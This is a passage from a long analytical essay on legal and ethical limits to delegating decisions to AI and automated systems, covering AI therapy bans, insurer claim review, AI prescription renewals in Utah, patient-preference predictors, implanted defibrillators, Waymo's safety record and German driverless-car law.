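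The complaint about exceptions is stronger, but it applies to some more than others. Letting police search a station for a kidnapped child, with a judge's permission, hardly weakens the ban on watching everyone else. Treating later identification more leniently than live identification is much harder to justify. If the ban exists so that people can attend a demonstration without the state recording who they are, identifying them from footage a day later does the same harm.

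## Therapy and the refusal of medical care

U.S. states license doctors and therapists, so state legislatures have written many of the limits on AI in medicine. Illinois has barred AI from acting as a therapist. California lets an insurer's software help review claims, but only a clinician may refuse treatment as medically unnecessary. Utah has instead suspended some of its licensing rules so that AI can renew prescriptions.

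### What Illinois prohibits

*Public Act 104-0054*, an Illinois law that took effect in August 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public in the state, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

Therapists may still use AI to schedule appointments, handle billing and draft messages about logistics. They may also use it to keep notes, look for trends in anonymised client data and find outside services. If the software works from a recording or transcript of a session, the therapist must first tell the client in writing what the software is for and get consent. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent. The therapist remains fully responsible for everything the software produces.

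She may not let AI make therapeutic decisions by itself, detect a client's emotions or communicate with clients therapeutically. Under the act, therapeutic communication includes "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy". While she is on holiday, her software could move a client's appointment but could not ask how he has been coping with his panic attacks. She seems to be allowed to use a treatment plan written by AI if she reviews and approves it, though the act sets no standard for the review.

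This limit is absolute, since no trial result would lift it. The ban on detecting emotions is stricter than the European one, which exempts medical uses. But the act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so it is unclear how the rules apply to psychiatrists, who were Weizenbaum's example. The act also exempts religious counselling, peer support and self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy.

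The state can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing. It appears to have announced none by late November 2026, but the act has still had some effect. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, an app built for therapy, had become unavailable to users in Illinois. The app showed them a message that the law had banned products like Ash while leaving unregulated chatbots free to cause harm.

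According to The National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025), the law's stated aims were to protect patients from "unregulated and unqualified AI products" and to protect the jobs of the state's behavioural health providers. Protecting patients would justify requiring chatbots to qualify, as therapists must. Of the two aims, only protecting jobs would justify a permanent ban, which would then be for the benefit of therapists rather than patients.

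### Evidence on therapy chatbots

The best evidence in favour of such chatbots comes from a trial at Dartmouth College by Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and colleagues (2025). They recruited 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to spend four weeks using Therabot, a chatbot they had built on a language model and trained on therapy dialogues. The other 104 went on a waiting list.

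Among the participants with depression, scores on a 27-point questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group. Four weeks later, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2 points. Anxiety and concerns about eating also improved more with Therabot. People used it for about six hours on average, and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

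The trial did not compare Therabot with a therapist, so it cannot show that the two are equally good. It compared Therabot with a waiting list, and people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which may make any treatment look better. Staff also monitored the conversations and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. If Therabot made mistakes at the same rate with 100,000 unsupervised users, about 12,000 inappropriate replies would go uncorrected.

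In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Jared Moore and colleagues tested how chatbots behave without supervision. In one experiment, they described people with various conditions and asked language models questions such as whether they would be willing to work closely with the person. The models showed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression, and newer, larger models did no better than older ones. In another experiment, the researchers sent messages that a user with delusions or suicidal thoughts might write. One message mentioned a lost job and then asked about tall bridges, and some chatbots simply answered the question. Commercial therapy chatbots replied appropriately only about half the time, compared with 93% for human therapists.

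The study used scripted messages, so it measured the quality of replies, not what happened to patients. A chatbot that failed this test could still help most people who are merely anxious. But it would be a bad choice for someone in a crisis, and an app can't always identify those users in advance.

Longer use may also make people lonelier and more emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI (2025) ran a four-week randomised experiment with 981 adults and found that people who used ChatGPT more each day reported more of both. But the participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

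These studies all tested models that are now old. Published trials generally lag well behind the technology, so they are a poor guide to how the leading models of late 2026 would treat a depressed patient. Newer models may well handle the bridge question better, but they may also be more persuasive when they are wrong.

Another argument in Moore's paper is that a therapeutic relationship requires human characteristics, such as an identity and something at stake. Better models would not overcome this objection. Therabot's ratings show that people can feel a bond with software, but not that the software cares about them. How much this matters probably depends on the patient. Someone who wants to stop having panic attacks on the bus may not need her therapist to care. For someone who believes nobody would notice if he disappeared, a program that imitates concern might be a poor remedy, even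 if his questionnaire score improves.

### Patients who have no therapist

Jacobson has estimated that for every available provider in the United States, there are about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety alone. Without a chatbot, most of them would still not get an hour a week with a good therapist. The Dartmouth trial's waiting list is therefore roughly the right comparison for them, although it is a weakness if the question is whether software can replace therapists.

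A ban gives fairly good protection to patients who now see a therapist. Without it, a clinic or an insurer could move them to a chatbot to save money, and many would have little power to object.

The act does much less for a person in rural Illinois whose nearest therapist has a four-month waiting list. She can still talk to a general chatbot about her divorce. The act applies to those who provide, advertise or offer therapy, and the chatbot's developer can plausibly argue that it does none of these. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If the ban removes the apps that clinicians designed and tested but leaves the general chatbots, it may make her less safe.

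A conditional limit would suit her better. A state could require an app to pass a randomised trial, to have trained staff watching for emergencies and to hand over users in crisis to a person. It could separately forbid clinics and insurers from replacing a therapist with software unless the patient agrees. Patients can stop using a therapy app whenever they like, which a defendant cannot do with a judge, so patients' consent counts for more. That consent counts for less if they are delusional or suicidal, which is another reason to have staff watching.

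### Only a clinician may refuse

American health insurers often decide before a treatment whether it is medically necessary, and refuse to pay if they think it is not. According to West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* (2025), insurers denied about a quarter of claims in California in the year before the law took effect.

That law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024), allows insurers to use AI in these reviews. The software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and may not rely solely on group data. It also may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a doctor or another licensed professional competent in the clinical questions may do that, and they must first consider the recommendation of the patient's own doctor.

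Asymmetric delegation lets software approve requests for care but not refuse them. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests, and its software approves 800 within seconds and leaves the other 200 to clinicians. If the software wrongly approves a knee operation, the insurer pays for something it could have refused, but the patient gets what her own doctor recommended. If the software could refuse requests, its mistakes would leave patients in pain. The rule lets the insurer automate the decisions in which errors mostly harm the insurer itself.

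The text leaves some doubt about whether the 800 can be approved automatically. The ban mentions only denying, delaying and modifying care, and another provision lets an insurer's staff approve requests and doesn't require them to be clinicians. But the sentence after the ban says that only a clinician may make "a determination of medical necessity", which could cover approvals too. Automatic approval seems the better reading, since it would be strange to make patients wait for a doctor to confirm an approval.

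Supporters defended the law mainly by pointing to the shortcomings of algorithms. According to a press release from the California State Senate, an algorithm does not fully understand a patient's history and needs, and can make erroneous or biased decisions. That argument would no longer hold if software became better than clinicians, but the law would still require a clinician.

One reason to keep the rule even then is that an insurer saves money on each treatment it refuses, and it also chooses the software and its settings. It could quietly make the program a little stricter, and a patient would have great trouble proving it. A clinician has a licence to lose, and California requires any refusal sent to the patient's doctor to include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. This protection depends on the clinician reading the file, and insurers have been accused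 of having doctors sign refusals in bulk.

The law does not cover every way of refusing care. If a policy excludes a treatment, the insurer can refuse it without judging whether it is necessary. Delay is harder to police because, although the software may not delay care, it can send a request to a clinician who is already busy. Insurers normally have five business days to decide once they have the information they need, or 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to her health. An insurer could take most of that time to answer the patients it hopes will give up.

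### A queue with a budget

Aid agencies have a similar problem when they cannot help everyone. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a system intended to rank households for humanitarian aid according to judgements collected from people in several cultures. The system may put households in a queue for human review, but it may never reject anyone by itself. A person sets the weights for its seven criteria, can veto its choices and can ask why it ranked one family above another.

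Nowak supports the rule because people may lose their aid through a mistake. In Togo, a programme that used mobile phone data to find the poorest households missed 53% of those it was meant to reach in rural areas. A rule against automatic rejection would at least give someone a chance to notice such families. There is little evidence yet on whether AllotNet would do better. It passed all 16 planned checks, but these used a synthetic population whose preferences Nowak had written in advance, and nobody has trained AllotNet on real data.

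The rule also protects people less than it seems to. Suppose an agency has enough money for 1,000 households and the system puts 3,000 in the queue. A family in position 2,500 will get nothing, even though neither the machine nor a person has rejected it. Reviewers who start at the top may run out of money before they see its file. For the rule to work, reviewers would have to read some files from the bottom of the queue before spending the budget. California's insurers do not have quite this problem, because the law requires an answer to each request.

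### Utah's trial of automatic renewals

In Utah, an AI system made by the company Doctronic can now renew prescriptions for patients on long-term medication. It does so under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for 12 months, with one possible extension. The state promised not to enforce certain licensing rules as long as the company followed the agreed procedure.

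The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software checks the details against a national prescription database, then asks whether the drug is working and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also looks for dangerous combinations with her other drugs. If everything fits the clinical guidelines, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to her pharmacy. Otherwise, it refers the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any time.

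The Utah system may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances, but the 192 drugs it may renew include blood thinners, contraceptives and common antidepressants. Illinois, by contrast, does not allow an AI to offer a patient reassurance as part of therapy.

According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, a renewal costs $4, and the company has malpractice insurance that holds the system to the same standard as a physician. Patients also keep their right to sue. But the agreement allows the named prescriber of a renewal to be a clinician who never dealt with the patient, and who may therefore have made no decision about the prescription. The state promised not to discipline clinicians for relying on the AI in this way.

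In an April letter, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the trial of AI prescription renewals and objected that the board had learned of the agreement only afterwards. According to KSL's *Should AI be allowed to renew prescriptions?*, they argued that every refill requires a fresh assessment and that patients who go without one may stay on outdated treatment "for months or years". A critic quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but the AI system cannot.

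State officials refused to suspend it, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal. In a memorandum published in May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether the system should need access to a patient's full health record, and compared this with the information American clinicians usually rely on for renewals. The comparison is fair, since a hurried doctor may renew a prescription without speaking to the patient.

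Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them, and either the first or a second physician agreed with 97%. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of these referrals too cautious.

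For every 1,000 requests, this means the system recommended about 720 renewals, about 22 of which neither physician supported. About 87 of the 280 referrals were unnecessary. The system made more unnecessary referrals than unsupported renewals, and one of Doctronic's founders said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would save some patients time but could also increase the number of bad renewals.

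The evidence is fairly weak. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, who could see the AI's recommendations, so automation bias may have raised the rate of agreement. The state has begun an independent review. A status report from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy after about three months recorded no serious safety incidents, but outside testers had found weaknesses that a dishonest user might exploit. The office had no robust evidence of benefits at that point.

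Utah has nevertheless gone further. It kept the Doctronic trial but dropped two drugs from the list, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). In October it approved a trial in which software from Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne, using eight creams and gels. A second company, August AI, received permission to renew prescriptions for adults with stable conditions, and its software must also screen them for suicidal thoughts, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Human review is supposed to shrink in stages:

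| Physician's role | Doctronic | Nolla |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews every prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Reviews every prescription afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Checks a sample each month | 5–10% | At least 10% |

This is a conditional limit in practice, and more explicit than most. Its weak point is the last stage, when physicians check only 5–10% of renewals. If Doctronic's early results held, they would see only one or two of the 22 doubtful ones. Checking a sample can reveal a rising error rate, but it won't protect most of the patients affected.

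John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told reporters that AI should not practise medicine alone unless it meets very high standards, which he did not think it could do. Supporters answer that there may soon be too few people to do the work. An executive at Intermountain Health, a large hospital group, expects up to 40% of today's providers to have retired by 2035, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

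Doctronic's system has the same basic structure as asymmetric delegation in California, but that structure protects people only when a wrong approval is safer than a wrong refusal. An insurer's approval only covers payment for treatment that a doctor has requested, while Doctronic's approval may be the last medical judgement before the patient takes the pill. If she takes a blood thinner and has started to bleed, approving the drug is more dangerous than refusing it.

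### Predicting what a patient would want

At the end of life, there may be no safe choice between treating a patient and withholding treatment. Suppose an 81-year-old woman has a severe stroke, cannot speak and will die without a ventilator. She left no instructions. Doctors would usually ask her family what she would have chosen, a standard that lawyers call substituted judgement.

Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler (2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in imagined situations, and relatives or other representatives tried to guess their answers. The guesses were right 68% of the time. Representatives whom the patients had picked themselves did no better, and neither did those who had discussed the subject with the patients beforehand. In a later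 review, Wendler and Annette Rid (2011) found that at least a third of people who make treatment decisions for others suffer emotionally as a result, often for months and sometimes for years.

Rid and Wendler (2014) therefore proposed a "patient preference predictor", which would estimate a patient's wishes from what similar people say they want. An early version by Shalowitz and colleagues (2007) used no AI, only the rule that people want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of keeping the ability to reason, remember and communicate. In the scenarios they examined, the rule was right about 78% of the time, the same as relatives.

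Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) suggested a more personal version. They would train a language model on the patient's emails, posts, medical records and earlier decisions, so that it predicts her wishes rather than those of women her age. They argued that this was technically feasible but did not test its accuracy. Such a model might draw on a remark that her children never heard, but it might also treat a joke about "pulling the plug" as a real wish.

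Accuracy can be a misleading measure here. If 78 patients out of 100 would want the ventilator, a program that always answers yes is right 78% of the time and wrong about every patient who would refuse. Studies also check predictions against what healthy or moderately ill people say they would want in an imagined future. Some of those people would change their minds once they were in that situation, and nobody can ask the woman on the ventilator whether the prediction about her was right.

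Another objection, which would apply even to a perfect predictor, is that predicting what she would choose is not the same as choosing on her behalf. Her daughter can listen to the doctors, ask whether there is any hope of speech, remember how her mother felt about her own father's death, and then take responsibility for an answer. The program only produces a probability, and someone still has to choose the cut-off, as in parole.

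Nathaniel Sharadin (2018) made a related criticism of predictors based on other people's preferences. Most of us would hesitate to convict a man of sneaking into a stadium just because most of the crowd had done so. Similarly, if a woman needs a ventilator, it seems the wrong sort of reason to withhold it that most women of her age and religion refuse one. Earp's personalized predictor partly avoids this problem, because its evidence would come from her own life.

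Defenders, including Wendler, reply that patients mainly care about getting the treatment they would have wanted, and that a more accurate method respects their autonomy better than a relative's guess. But many patients also seem to care about who decides. Christina Puchalski and colleagues (2000) asked seriously ill and elderly hospital patients what should happen if they could no longer decide about resuscitation. More than 70% preferred that their family and doctor decide, even over their own stated preferences. For these patients, a program that correctly predicted their choice about resuscitation could still go against what they wanted.

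The patient could make this choice while she is well. She could write that her daughter should decide alone, that her daughter should see the prediction first, or even that doctors should follow the prediction if nobody can be reached. In the last case she would have delegated the decision herself, so the objection that nobody decided on her behalf would be much weaker. Without such an instruction, asymmetric delegation does not help. Letting the program approve the ventilator but not refuse it could keep her alive for months in a condition she would have hated, even though the rule seems cautious.

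## Machines already trusted with life and death

Hundreds of thousands of people have an implanted defibrillator, which decides when to shock their heart to keep them alive, and few doctors would want to take it away from them. Passengers in several American cities also ride in driverless cars. Some opponents of delegation hold that no machine should ever decide matters of life and death. Either these machines are objectionable too, or that principle is too broad.

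### How a defibrillator decides to deliver a shock

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator is a battery-powered device that sits under the skin, usually with a wire into the heart. Its main purpose is to stop ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping blood. The patient faints within seconds and usually dies within minutes unless a shock restores the rhythm.

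The device measures the time between heartbeats and compares it with cut-offs chosen by a cardiologist. One trial protocol, *Prospective study of continuous rhythm monitoring in patients*, gives a typical rule. If at least 30 of the last 40 intervals are shorter than 250 milliseconds (more than 240 beats a minute), the device delivers high-energy shocks. If the intervals are between 250 and 320 milliseconds, it first sends a burst of quick electrical pulses and shocks only if the burst fails.

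At 240 beats a minute, 30 beats take 7.5 seconds. The defibrillator then needs a few more seconds to charge, and it delivers the shock without anyone's approval. It needs no AI, but the cardiologist who set the general rule months earlier has still delegated to it the decision about whether this patient's heart meets that rule.

To replace it, a person would have to watch the patient's heart trace day and night with a charged defibrillator at hand. Hospitals come fairly close, but more than 30% of the patients in an American hospital registry waited over two minutes for a shock, according to *Automated external cardioversion defibrillation monitoring in cardiac arrest*. Each minute of delay raises the likelihood of death by 7–10%.

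Implantable defibrillators also give shocks that patients don't need. *Long-Term Complications Related to Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices* reports that in one trial about 10% of patients received an inappropriate shock within a year, and about 15% within five years. The most common cause is a less dangerous fast rhythm that the device misclassifies as a deadly one. *When an Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator can Kill your Patient!* (Fontoura, Silvestrini and colleagues, 2021) describes a 19-year-old whose device misclassified electrical noise as fibrillation. Two of the mistaken shocks caused real fibrillation, and the patient needed four more shocks.

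Doctors accept mistaken shocks from implanted defibrillators because the devices save more lives than they endanger. In MADIT II, a trial of 1,232 heart attack survivors, 14.2% of the patients with a defibrillator died over an average of 20 months, compared with 19.8% of those without one. The device therefore prevented five or six deaths per 100 patients, even after counting any deaths caused by mistaken shocks. Within two years, about 13% of the defibrillator patients received a painful shock they didn't need.

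Some public defibrillators leave the final step to a person. *The Automatic External Cardioverter-Defibrillator* distinguishes "automatic" devices, which deliver the shock themselves, from "automated" ones, which analyse the heart rhythm and prompt a bystander to press a button. The bystander usually can't read a heart trace, so she can't meaningfully check the diagnosis. But she can see whether somebody is touching the patient, which the device may not detect, so it makes sense to have her press the button.

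### What a driverless car decides in an emergency

A driverless car uses cameras, radar and laser sensors to locate the objects around it. Its software predicts where each may go, compares possible paths for the car and picks one that scores well on safety, traffic rules and progress. It repeats this many times a second. In an emergency, it mostly decides how hard to brake and whether to steer.

In January 2026 a car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica. Waymo says the car braked from 17 miles an hour to under 6 before impact, according to Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026). That would have cut the energy of the impact by about 88%. At 17 miles an hour, a driver who took a second to react would have travelled 7.6 metres before braking.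 Waymo says its car did better than an attentive driver would have, but federal investigators are still examining the crash. They may also ask whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly so close to the school.

Driverless cars mostly distribute small risks among people on the road, though stories about them often have the car choose which of two pedestrians to kill. If a car leaves a cyclist an extra half metre, it moves half a metre closer to the oncoming lorry. Engineers have to decide how the software should weigh the two risks, and the car applies their decision thousands of times a day.

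### How safe are Waymo's cars?

Kusano and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) appears to be the newest peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers. It covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel, and Waymo's own safety researchers wrote it. They sorted crashes into 11 types and calculated the human benchmark by dividing crashes in police records by the miles people drove in the same areas, on the same kinds of road and in the same kinds of vehicle.

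Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). Human Progress lists the study's other reductions in injury crashes, including 93% for single-vehicle crashes, 92% for crashes involving pedestrians and 82% for crashes involving cyclists.

One difficulty is that people often don't report their crashes, while Waymo has to. If a third of human injury crashes go unreported, researchers must multiply the recorded human rate by 1.5 to get the true one. This correction has a modest effect on the result, since an 80% reduction with it would still be 70% without it.

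Independent researchers have reached similar conclusions. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, examined crashes from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found that Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver and had 64 crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower overall.

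If we treat the 64 crashes as independent random events, the 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction is roughly 59% to 75%. The researchers also had to judge from written descriptions which crashes a driver would have reported, and the interval leaves out that uncertainty. But even if the right number were 100 instead of 64, Waymo would still have had about half as many crashes as human drivers.

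There are several other objections to these comparisons:

- *Waymo's cars often drive empty.* There are then fewer people to injure, which can make the injury rate look better than it should, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out. This doesn't affect the 68% figure, which counts crashes rather than injuries.
- *The human benchmark includes old cars.* A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles partly answers this. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than even the newest human-driven cars with modern driver assistance.
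- *The human driver is too low a bar.* Streetsblog USA (2026) reports this criticism. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or texting, so a sober and careful driver may gain much less by switching. But most robotaxis share the road with average drivers, and for the other people on that road the average is the relevant comparison.
- *Other companies may be worse.* IIHS could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its driverless mileage.

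None of these studies shows how many lives the cars save. American drivers cause roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so we would expect only about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles of ordinary driving. Waymo reached 200 million miles in February 2026, but we would expect human drivers to cause only about 2.4 deaths over that distance, which is still too few for a reliable comparison. Waymo reports 0.01 crashes with serious injuries per million miles, compared with 0.21 for human drivers, which suggests that its death rate will also be lower.

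### Four recalls in a year

A good average can hide particular weaknesses. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow for a flooded road but not stop, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). In June it recalled 3,871 cars after cars had driven into closed sections of freeway at least 13 times, Motor1 reported.

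On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One again concerns closed freeway lanes. The other follows a crash at an intersection where a police officer was directing traffic. The car stopped at the officer's signal, but then something blocked its view of him. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) says it then rolled forward and hit another vehicle. Earlier in November, California had barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. Federal regulators are also investigating why its cars kept passing stopped school buses after a software update that should have prevented this.

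A software fault can affect every car in the fleet, just as a faulty target profile can affect every drone that uses it, but Waymo can correct thousands of cars with one update. The freeway problems also show that a safety record proves little outside the conditions that produced it. Waymo's cars did not carry passengers on freeways during the period IIHS studied, so the 68% reduction is almost no evidence about whether they should drive there.

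California responded by closing only one kind of road to the cars, and it can presumably lift the ban once Waymo has fixed the fault. Moor thought people should treat such cars in roughly this way.

### A German limit inside a permitted use

Germany amended its road traffic act in 2021 to permit driverless cars in approved areas, but the act restricts what they may decide. Section 1e of the official text, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), requires the cars to have a system for avoiding accidents and reducing harm. If a car can't avoid all harm, it must give human life the highest priority, so it should hit a parked van rather than a cyclist. If every option endangers someone, it may not weigh people's lives differently based on personal characteristics.

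This limit is absolute, so a car that could tell without error that one pedestrian was 8 and another was 80 would still have to ignore their ages when deciding whom to endanger. It could presumably use their ages to prevent a dilemma, for example by slowing down near a child because children run into the road.

The rule follows the work of a 14-member ethics commission under Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge. The transport ministry (BMVI) published the commission's report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). The commission was willing to let machines make dangerous decisions in traffic. It thought the state could license automated cars if they caused less harm than human drivers, and that introducing them might even be an ethical duty.

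The commission took a different view of genuine dilemmas between one life and another. It thought no program could settle these beyond ethical question, because they depend on details that nobody can predict. A human driver who kills one person to save several others acts unlawfully under German law, but a court can consider the circumstances afterwards and decide that he was not to blame. The commission doubted that engineers could turn such judgements into general instructions written beforehand. Engineers also have time to deliberate, so they can't be excused, as the driver might be, for having had to decide in an instant.

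The commission prohibited any distinction by age, gender or physical or mental condition, and said that victims must not be offset against one another. In a similar ruling in 2006, Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane. The limit therefore applies to people as well as machines, since the German state may not rank innocent people's lives itself or let a car do so.

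But the commission also said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable", which seems to contradict the ban on offsetting victims. One way to reconcile the two is to consider the risk before anyone knows who will be where. Suppose a car must endanger either five people or one, and you are equally likely to be any of the six. Your chance of being in danger is 5/6 if the car spares the one and 1/6 if it spares the five, so everyone has reason to prefer a rule that spares the five. But a rule that spares men rather than women would lower men's risk by raising women's.

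The German rule is probably wise, but the case for it is stronger for gender and disability than for age. Everyone who is old was once young, so a rule that favours children would give each person a better chance of a long life. Participants in the Moral Machine, an online survey of millions of people, tended to favour sparing the young. But someone already 80 when such a rule took effect would only lose by it, and if a car may rank people by age, it is hard to see why it should ignore a terminal illness.

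The rule may be difficult to apply to less personal facts. A car might calculate that it would do less damage by hitting a cyclist with a helmet than one without. Acting on that calculation would put the cyclist at greater risk for having taken more care, even though it involves no judgement about whose life is worth more.

The same section of German law divides authority between people and the car in an unusual way. A human supervisor need not watch the car constantly, but she and the passengers must be able to switch off its autonomous driving at any time. If she orders a manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the car must not carry it out and must bring itself to a safe stop.

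There has been little chance to see how any of this works. *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026) reports that driverless cars had not reached German roads in significant numbers by May 2026, although many cities were running trials.

### Guns that fire at missiles

For decades, some weapons have also decided when to fire. Many warships carry the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun. When the crew switches it to automatic mode, it tracks nearby objects and fires at those whose speed and course match an attack on the ship. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in less than seven seconds, so no officer could examine and approve each target.

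These systems sometimes hit the wrong target. During a 1996 exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down the American plane towing its practice target, though both crew members ejected and survived. In 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq and killed both men on board. A British inquiry found that the system had classified the plane as an anti-radar missile and that the operators had about a minute to respond. The operators took part in the decision to fire, but they had too little time to correct the mistake.

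Few campaigners want to ban ship defences against missiles, but in practice their acceptance depends on crews using these weapons where they are unlikely to hit people.

### What separates these machines from an executioner

Four differences might explain why people accept these machines but object to a machine that passes a death sentence or carries out a targeted killing.

| Case | Must someone act within seconds? | Does it aim to protect the person affected? | Has that person agreed? | Does it pick someone out to be harmed? |
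|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implanted defibrillator | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
| Driverless car in an emergency | Yes | Yes, along with others | Only passengers | No |
| Ship's gun against a missile | Yes | No, it protects the crew | Nobody is in the missile | No |
| Death sentence | No | No | No | Yes |
| Targeted killing | Sometimes | No | No | Yes |

Speed explains why a person can't do the defibrillator's job or approve each shot from a ship's gun. But it doesn't make delegating a decision acceptable. An automatic gun at a border could shoot a man before he got across, when a guard would have been too slow, but that is hardly a reason to use one. Speed isn't necessary either, since many cities allow driverless taxis even though people are able to drive them.

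**Protecting the person affected** accurately describes what a defibrillator does, but it is too narrow to cover the ship's gun, which protects the crew from a missile. It may also permit too much, because it could let a program lock a suicidal man in a psychiatric ward for his own protection, and many people would still want a doctor to make that decision.

Consent matters a lot for an implanted defibrillator, because a patient can refuse it or later ask a doctor to turn off the shocks. But the child in Santa Monica never agreed to share the road with Waymo's software, and a man who collapses at a railway station doesn't agree to a shock from the defibrillator on the wall. Consent also isn't always sufficient, since a defendant may accept an AI trial only because he is desperate to get out of jail.

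**Picking someone out to be harmed** separates the cases best. One test is whether the decision would still have achieved its aim if the person had escaped unharmed. When a car brakes too late and hits a pedestrian, everyone would have been happier if she had jumped clear. If a condemned man survives his execution, the state has failed in its aim. A targeted killing also fails if the target survives, because although its ultimate purpose may be to protect others, his death is the means.

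The test also works for a car that steers towards one pedestrian to avoid five. The five would be just as safe if the one pedestrian weren't there, so his injury isn't the means of saving them. The German rule prohibits choosing him because he is old, which would come closer to singling out a victim.

A harder case is a pilot who deliberately flies his plane at a warship. The gun may kill him, but it fires because of the plane's course, and it would have done its job if he had turned away or ejected. The test therefore allows the gun to fire. But an army could use the same reasoning to describe an attack on a rifleman as an attack on his rifle. To prevent this, we have to look at the system's target profile. If the profile describes a human being, harming that person is the means, whatever the army calls the attack. The test still protects a tank's crew less than a rifleman, a weakness also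 found in the Red Cross proposal on autonomous weapons.

Organ transplants show that the test doesn't cover every decision about who lives. Since 2002, American hospitals have offered livers largely according to a formula that estimates how soon each patient would die without one. The patient ranked second may die, but nobody singled him out for harm, and his doctors would be glad if he recovered. The formula could still treat him unfairly, so a machine that passes this test may need other limits.

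At the other extreme, a speed camera picks out a driver to penalise him, and few people think a €60 fine requires a human decision. The rule should therefore cover only grave harm.

The remaining, narrower rule is that no machine should have the power to select a person for death, imprisonment or a similarly grave harm when that harm is the decision's purpose or the means to it. The rule would prohibit a machine from passing a death sentence, ordering a targeted killing or committing the suicidal man to a locked ward, because confining him is the means of protecting him. It would permit the defibrillator, the driverless car and the ship's gun. But it still needs a justification, since someone who would trust a perfectly accurate machine to drive may ask why an equally accurate one shouldn't pass sentence.

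## Which reasons support a permanent limit

A permanent ban on machines selecting people for death or prison needs a reason that would hold even if the machines never made a mistake. The table gives the main reason for each limit, whether that reason depends on how well the machine performs, and whether the law makes the limit absolute.

| Case | Main reason for the limit | Does the reason depend on performance? | Is the limit absolute in law? |
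|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons that target people | Nobody deliberates about the person who dies | No | No: there is no treaty |
| Nuclear launch | Nobody can undo a mistaken launch | Yes, but nobody knows how to test for it | No: governments have only made promises |
| Claude in autonomous weapons | The model is unreliable | Yes | No: a contract term |
| Claude in mass surveillance | The state would learn too much about people | No | No: a contract term |
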